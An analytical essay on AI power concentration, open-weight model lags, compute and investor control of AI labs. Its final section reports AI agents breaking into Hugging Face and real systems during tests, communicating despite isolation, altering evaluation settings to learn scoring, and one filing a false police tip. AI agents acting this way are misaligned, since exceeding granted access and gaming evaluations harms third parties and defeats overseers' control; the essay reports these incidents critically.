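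Hadshar and Davidson also think the alternative to merging may not be so bad. Governments could regulate several competing projects, and the companies would have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Merging could strengthen or weaken security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could get the best government help, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it sooner.

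### A single prize

A monopoly would also make power easier to seize, because a president, a project director or a group of officials would need to capture only one organisation. Forethought warns that, with a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. No competitor could detect secret loyalties in the project's models, as in Forethought's fictional coup. The project would also have no commercial reason to share its best systems with the public.

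Good rules could reduce the danger. For example, the project could license several companies to adapt and sell its models, and limit its own right to fund political lobbying or invest in the media. But Forethought points out that these limits would be a matter of policy, whereas a company with competitors has to offer good products to survive. It would be much easier for a powerful project to abandon its own rules than to escape competition.

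For these reasons, Forethought, in its report on coups, accepts a single project only if other risks make it necessary, and suggests the legislature might then have to approve top appointments. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) draws on expert interviews and takes no position on whether to centralise. It warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than the existing arrangement does.

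The exception for other risks requires a hard comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger would cut the chance of an AI disaster from 10 to 6 per cent but raise the chance of permanent capture from 5 to 12 per cent. The merger would be worthwhile only if capture were less than four sevenths as bad as the disaster. People who expect a fairly benign ruler might accept the merger. Those who expect a tyrant, or who think AI is unlikely to cause a disaster, would reject it.

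### Restricted access to Mythos

No government has brought AI development into a single project, but on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that, for safety reasons, it didn't plan to make its powerful new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in a system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic feared that attackers would soon have similar tools and wanted defenders to fix the flaws first.

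Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners: the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation, Cisco and Apple. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups working on the security of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and modify.

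In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose partners because a successful attack on their software would cause catastrophic harm. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, including a later version of Mythos.

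The software developer Simon Willison defended the original decision on the day of the announcement, in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The early results support him to some extent, since the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June. But Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck.

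Critics were more worried about who was making the decision. *The coup that arrived early*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares Project Glasswing with Forethought's warnings about exclusive access and suggests that institutions meant to prevent such dangers may be reproducing them. A private company was deciding whose computers mattered most and whom to trust with a tool for breaking into everyone else's. The three companies that dominate cloud computing were all among the first to get access. They were sensible choices because so many people depend on their software, but for the same reason, choosing organisations by their importance will tend to favour those that are already powerful.

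Project Glasswing is better evidence for briefly delaying wider access to a model than for lasting control by a few. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and it kept widening access. Anthropic also didn't have final control over access to its models, since the US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

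### Who decides who works at the frontier?

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but rejects the idea that a few companies should manage them for everyone. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he objects to a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do the most advanced work only if a handful of companies let them.

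His example is a different Anthropic policy, under which the company's software could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thought the deeper problem was that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. Anthropic was protecting itself from competition as well as controlling a dangerous technology, and outsiders can't easily tell those motives apart when the restriction is secret.

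Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as it has in medicine and aviation, and that many people must be free to look for them. He wants universities, companies, governments and philanthropists to build a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. The commons wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but he hopes it would explore ideas those companies overlook.

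The comparison with aviation works best for failures that people can survive and study. Engineers learn from a crash, but there may be no second chance after an engineered pandemic. Konwinski's commons would also have to decide which researchers could use its most dangerous models. It could decide in public, with people from many institutions involved, but it would still have to turn some researchers away.

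## Does a lead in AI grow or shrink?

How much a researcher loses by working outside the frontier depends on the lag, which is the time a follower takes to reach a capability the leader already has. Nobody can hold a monopoly on advanced AI for long if the lag stays short, but a lead of a few months could become permanent if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

Most measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed models, which run only on systems their developers control. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months.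 The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

### Why the measurements disagree

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better. Because test scores are noisy, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. They treated the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, which is a generous standard. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

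In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the difference between the two standards, so it is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

The measured gap depends even more on the choice of test. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This may be because developers of open models train on material that includes the public questions, or tune their models to familiar kinds of problem. But the larger figure may be too large. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI has also had access to material from a mathematics test that counts as private, which could have raised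 its scores.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, describes a gap that resets with each release cycle. A measurement taken on the day of a big open release will therefore show a smaller gap than an average over several months.

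Followers are further behind in some kinds of work than in others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. AISI also built a simulated company network. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them, but they test whether a model can carry out a long plan, which the short tasks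 don't.

Open models were still 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the best open model by then, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a score of 160 on Epoch's cyber index, compared with 157 for a closed model from March, 165 for Claude Mythos Preview from April, and 171 for the leaders in October. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's own researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treated GLM-5.3, which came about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, as having similar abilities. GLM-5.3 scored five points lower on Epoch's index, so whether the two are similar is partly a matter of judgement.

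The most recent result is similar. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, a lag of about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July.

Benchmark scores may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are in ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own research and design work, the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

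### Is the lag getting longer?

Raschka also worked out how far behind several major open-weight models were on the day their weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

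These figures show no trend, but other tests do. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since, although R1 has one of the longer lags in the table. The research firm SemiAnalysis compares models on tests suited to their time, because old tests become too easy to tell good models apart. On its scores, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which belongs to the family behind the original ChatGPT of November 2022, until July 2024. Open models matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in about seven months. The lag has therefore probably shortened since the first years, but it has changed little since early 2025.

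Extrapolating trends has been a poor way to predict the lag. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended the recent trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days. Dborin's average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

Whether one company could dominate depends more on the gap between the top companies than on their lead over open-weight models. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on Epoch's general index with 169 points each, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. In Epoch's May figures, a gap of eight points corresponded to a lag of about four months. At that rate, Google was about six weeks behind.

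### What a few months are worth

A lag in months shows how far ahead the leader is only if one also knows how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every *d* months, and the follower moves along the same path *L* months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$R = 2^{L/d}$$

One common measure of a model's capability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks double about every 3.6 months. Mozilla, using earlier METR data, had estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models.

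| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 16 times | 128 times |

If AI progress speeds up, the leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. With a four-month lag, the leader's models can now handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as the follower's can. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every month, the same lag would mean the leader's models could handle tasks 16 times as long.

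Small differences in doubling time can reverse a forecast. Mozilla found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones but doubled their time horizons every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if the leaders now double theirs every 3.6 months, as METR found, and open models haven't sped up too, the gap is slowly widening.

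Lyptus Research found that AI models' time horizons in offensive hacking, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, The Decoder reported. Open models were also about 5.7 months behind the leading models, so the leaders' time horizons were about twice as long.

These are ratios of task length, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful or dangerous. The leader's advantage is worth little to a customer if the follower's model can already do everything they need. But a small difference in task length could matter enormously if only the leader's model can do a whole research project without help.

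All the measured lags leave out part of the lead, because they start from the day a closed model became available. Epoch AI warns that leading developers don't always release their most capable models. If a company uses a new model internally for two months before releasing it, and followers match it four months after its release, the full lag is six months. At METR's doubling time, the leader would then be 3.2 times ahead instead of 2.2. Followers also have private models, which offsets some of this extra lead. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November.

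William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a fixed lag turns into an ever larger lead if growth is faster than exponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple formula with this property is

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}$$

where *A* is capability, *t* is the date and *T* is the date at which the formula would reach infinity. Real growth would hit some limit before then. A follower on the same path four months later has a capability of 1/(*T* − *t* + 4), with time in months.

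| Months until *T* | Time until the leader's next doubling | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 | 6 months | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 2 months | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 weeks | 5 times |

In this example, the follower makes no mistakes and loses no time, but it keeps falling further behind. With ordinary exponential growth, the leader's advantage would stay the same. If progress slowed to a stop, the follower would catch up.

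The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that the lag stays fixed. If the leader and the follower both did everything ten times faster, a four-month lag would shrink to 12 days, and the leader would be no further ahead in capability than before. But some parts of catching up, such as building a data centre, can't easily go faster, and a follower can't study a model that the leader hasn't released. An intelligence explosion would therefore help the leader most if the AI doing the research was private, or if followers didn't have enough chips to run their own.

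### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI now does a substantial part of AI research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

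The work AI can't do limits how much it can speed up research. Even if AI did 46 per cent of all research work instantly, the other 54 per cent would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1.85 times as fast. The real effect is probably smaller, because OpenAI's 46 per cent figure covers only tasks of one length that the company chose to give to agents. People also have to check the results, and experiments have to wait for chips.

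Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

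A steady rate doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. Research may get harder as the easier improvements run out, and AI could be making up for that. Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, said in an interview reported by The News International that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains. That term can mean anything from programmers using AI assistants to AI systems designing their successors, so his remark is weaker evidence than a steady index.

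METR's results suggest that more AI research could soon be automated. Its tests put the time horizon of the best models at about an hour in March 2025, and at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks by November 2026. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. But its clearest results come from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and much research consists of deciding which questions are worth asking. The time horizon has also been doubling faster, but this doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up, because companies were spending more on computing and staff over the same period.

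Help from AI could widen a lead even when everyone can buy the same models. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or more than $500,000 over 220 working days. OpenAI pays its own costs rather than list prices, and it can use models it hasn't released. A university or a small company would have to spend several times a researcher's salary to buy the same amount of help.

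A leader may also learn more from its users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says closed developers could dominate one area, possibly by training their models directly on user feedback. This is a prediction about the next few years, since user data contributed little to the industry's recent progress. According to Interconnects, the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

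### Who has the chips

Computing power is much more concentrated than the ability to build a good model. Nvidia sells most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs.

Each share gives a different kind of control. TSMC doesn't develop AI models, so its position favours one developer only if TSMC, or a government with influence over it, decides who gets chips. The three cloud companies rent much of their capacity to others, so they control far more computing than they use for their own models. They also develop AI themselves, so in a shortage each would have to choose between its own projects and those of its customers, some of whom compete with it.

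Computing power could make a lead compound in a way that knowledge can't, because competitors can pick up a discovery from a conversation or a published paper but can't get a data centre that way. If a better model brings in more revenue, and that revenue buys chips to run more experiments and train the next model, the leader gets further ahead with each new model. Investors can break this cycle by funding a promising follower before it has revenue, as long as someone has chips to sell it.

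### The United States and China

Open-weight models lag the best closed models by nearly the same amount as China lags the United States, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Chinese companies' closed models aren't necessarily better than these open ones. In Epoch AI's May data, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.

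US government estimates of the gap have been larger than Epoch's. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier. That estimate covers one model, whereas Epoch tracks whichever open model is best at the time. By July, CAISI thought that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that the best closed American models were still significantly more capable.

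Before Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials and company leaders had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) went too far, but the article reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building the visible parts of websites and apps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber tasks, and on the Progress Index it was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

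The gap in computing power is far larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less with the same electricity. Comparing two data centres doesn't measure the overall gap between the two countries, but the chip shortage affects every Chinese developer.

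Chinese developers have so far lagged only slightly despite having much less computing power, at least on tests like those in Epoch AI's index. Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly an eleventh of its speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, compared with GPT-5's 150.

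That could change once AI does most of the research. Chips would then do the work of researchers as well as laboratory equipment, so a country short of chips would be short of researchers too. China can now make up for some of its chip shortage with talented people, but that would help less as AI takes over more of their work.

### What a compounding lead would look like

A lead in AI compounds only if being ahead itself speeds up the leader's progress, but a lead can also grow for other reasons. If a leader's capability doubled every 3 months and a follower's every 3.6, a leader that started 2.2 times ahead would be about 3.5 times ahead after a year. The leader might have progressed faster just by buying more chips, in which case the follower could recover by buying as many.

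The lag in months is a poor way to detect a compounding lead. It measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, so if the leader made an enormous advance today, the lag would be only one day longer tomorrow. The gap in scores would widen at once. On Epoch's general index, that gap averaged 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points in the first five months of 2026, and Mozilla put it at 5 points on 1 September. Published models therefore show no sign of a compounding lead so far.

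Stronger evidence that a lead grows would be the same company staying in front over several rounds of releases and widening its gap on private tests, even though its followers' spending on computing grew as fast as its own. If the leader's progress per chip also sped up as its models took over more of the research, while followers without those models saw no such change, that would suggest that research done by AI was widening the gap.

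Most of that evidence is inside the companies. A record like Google's internal index would show an acceleration early, but outsiders know only what Google reports about it. Release dates are little help in measuring the lag between a company having a model and the public getting it. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners 13 days before releasing it to the public, and could use it internally for some time before that. To measure the full lag, an outside body would need to know when each model first reached its level of ability, including models the company never released.

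## Do investors control the AI companies, and do they make them hasty?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment, according to plans listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. By late October, the same four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

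Investors who put up this much money may want it back quickly, and might push developers to take risks. To succeed, they would need power over the companies, through votes or control of funding.

### What the companies are worth and who owns them

AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public at that price on 19 November, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Six months earlier, investors had valued it at $965 billion. Seven technology companies bought more shares in a private sale at the same time. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales.

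OpenAI isn't publicly traded yet. It filed confidentially for a listing in June but hasn't set a date. A private funding round in November valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). In May it was valued at $852 billion.

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, before listing in June at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, so xAI no longer has a valuation of its own. The AI division lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. SpaceX as a whole lost $4.9 billion that year, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), so its other businesses offset part of the AI loss.

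| Company | Latest valuation | Largest known holders | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Microsoft, about 27%; OpenAI Foundation, about 26% | The Foundation |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4% | A trust chooses four directors, the founders three |
| SpaceX | $1.765 trillion at listing | Elon Musk, 48.4% | Musk |

The OpenAI percentages date from October 2025, and later sales of new shares have probably lowered both.

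An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on profits, but AI companies have largely separated the two. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares worth roughly $420 billion at the listing price. They can expect about 28 per cent of any profits it pays out, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. The seven companies in the private sale, which included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought the same kind of share.

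Many of these investors are also Anthropic's competitors or suppliers. Google builds the rival Gemini models, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. A few technology companies will therefore collect a good part of the profits whichever developer wins, which matters to anyone worried about ownership. But they also have less reason to want a race, because if Google takes a customer from Anthropic, Google's Anthropic shares lose some of their value.

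The two listings also let ordinary savers buy shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, but only after early investors had made most of the gains to date.

### OpenAI's charity and its investors

OpenAI is the best test of whether a charitable structure can withstand investors, because it began with no investors. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded it in 2015 as a non-profit, which has no shareholders and must serve its stated purpose. Competition was already a motive. In an email that year, later disclosed in litigation, Altman told Musk that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

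Donations couldn't pay for the computing power that OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company, and OpenAI capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later.

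On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would come back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

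The board had full legal authority, and no shareholders could vote it out, but it couldn't run OpenAI without the staff. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many also stood to make money, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Investors' money therefore influenced the outcome partly through the employees. Microsoft's offer to hire them also made their threat to leave believable.

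It's less clear that the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Either way, the episode shows that a charity's board may be unable to remove a chief executive whom the staff and investors support.

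Investors then pressed OpenAI to change its structure. When the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion funding round, the terms allowed it to cut its investment sharply if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had already proposed turning the non-profit into a shareholder without control of the company. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law.

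When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, but only the Foundation appoints the board (Pritchard 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). Under conditions set by the attorneys general, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security, and the Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

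The charity gave up the caps in return for keeping control. Suppose the investors' caps had totalled $1 trillion and OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion. The charity would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, whereas a 26 per cent stake would bring it $2.6 trillion. With caps of that size, the new terms are better for the charity only if total payouts stay below about $1.35 trillion. The charity also has rights to extra shares, which would narrow the gap. The caps were a remedy for the outcome that Trammell and Patel fear, but OpenAI removed them before they could have had much effect.

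The OpenAI Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 per cent of that sum, though it has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Nearly all of its wealth is in OpenAI, so holding back a profitable model would shrink the charity's budget. After the restructuring, almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves.

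Musk tried to undo the arrangement in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused its leaders of breaking their promises in pursuit of profit. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to the charity, the for-profit company dismantled, and Altman and company president Greg Brockman removed. In May 2026 an advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

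The case ended before the jury could consider whether OpenAI had misused donations, so no court has decided whether it wronged its charity. Musk also runs a competitor and stood to gain from OpenAI's defeat.

OpenAI's charity has kept formal control through ten years and several enormous investment rounds, which is more than many critics expected. But it lost its one open fight with its chief executive and gave up its claim to most of the profits OpenAI would make in the most lucrative outcomes. Its position now depends partly on two state officials who were willing to bargain on its behalf.

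### Founders' votes at Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. They decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them control the vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Selling more shares to the public doesn't dilute the founders' voting power.

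The founders' financial stake is much smaller. They plan to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a gift worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Their whole holding is therefore worth about $140 billion, or 9 per cent of the company. The gift would leave them with about 2 per cent, but it wouldn't include the special share.

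Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares, presents the trust as a way to balance profit against the company's public purpose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees can only advise and choose directors, not set strategy or manage the company from day to day.

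A majority of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust's four directors could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, Anthropic's staff could use votes to oppose a dismissal, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, though he expects it to run the company if several founders leave.

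SpaceX has no comparable check. Holders of its Class B shares have ten votes per share and elect a majority of the board, while holders of the Class A shares sold to the public have one vote per share. SpaceX had 8.25 billion Class A and 5.33 billion Class B shares in October, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Someone who held only Class B shares could therefore outvote everyone else with 23 per cent of all shares, and elect most of the board with 20 per cent.

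Musk holds far more than that. According to *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026), he had over 82 per cent of the votes in August, down from 85.1 per cent before the listing. Raising $85.7 billion from investors reduced his share of the votes by about three percentage points. SpaceX's charter also lets Musk run businesses that compete with the company, Fortune (2026) reported. If Musk wanted to delay a model for a year, or release it without testing, shareholders couldn't stop him.

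### How investors can apply pressure without votes

Outside investors don't control any of the three companies through votes. They can still refuse to supply more money, and many have contracts that give them other rights.

AMD, which makes AI chips, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. The deal rewards Anthropic for expanding quickly, but not for skipping safety tests. Other contracts give suppliers rights if Anthropic misses rent payments. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

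Anthropic's bills may matter more. The company has promised to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $71 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is about $8 billion every six weeks, whether or not Anthropic is training a new model. If it delayed training, it could still use the chips to serve customers, but during a long delay it would be paying for capacity it had ordered on the assumption of rapid growth.

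Anthropic can afford to wait for now. It had $131 billion before it sold shares, according to Mowshowitz. Together with the proceeds, that would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over. The sale also slightly reduced its suppliers' leverage, because Google and AMD immediately paid $12.5 billion that they had agreed to provide later, subject to conditions.

### Signs of haste

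The most serious public evidence of carelessness is a break-in by OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The same month, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and changed the settings of an evaluation.

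Anthropic made similar mistakes. In four incidents it disclosed between July and September, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In October it reported further unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

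METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

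That is a worrying basis for safety, since Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. If METR is right, the risk would rise with each new model unless the safeguards improved too. But METR could reach this judgement only because Anthropic let it examine confidential material, and a company with more to hide could have refused.

None of these failures proves haste, since engineers also make mistakes when they work slowly on something new. Still, isolating a test properly takes little besides time, and several companies failed to do it within a few months. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

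Control differs widely among these companies. A charity controls OpenAI, founders and a trust share control of Anthropic, and the founders of Meta and Google hold most of the votes through shares with extra voting power. If shareholder pressure were the main cause of carelessness, the companies best protected from it should be more careful.

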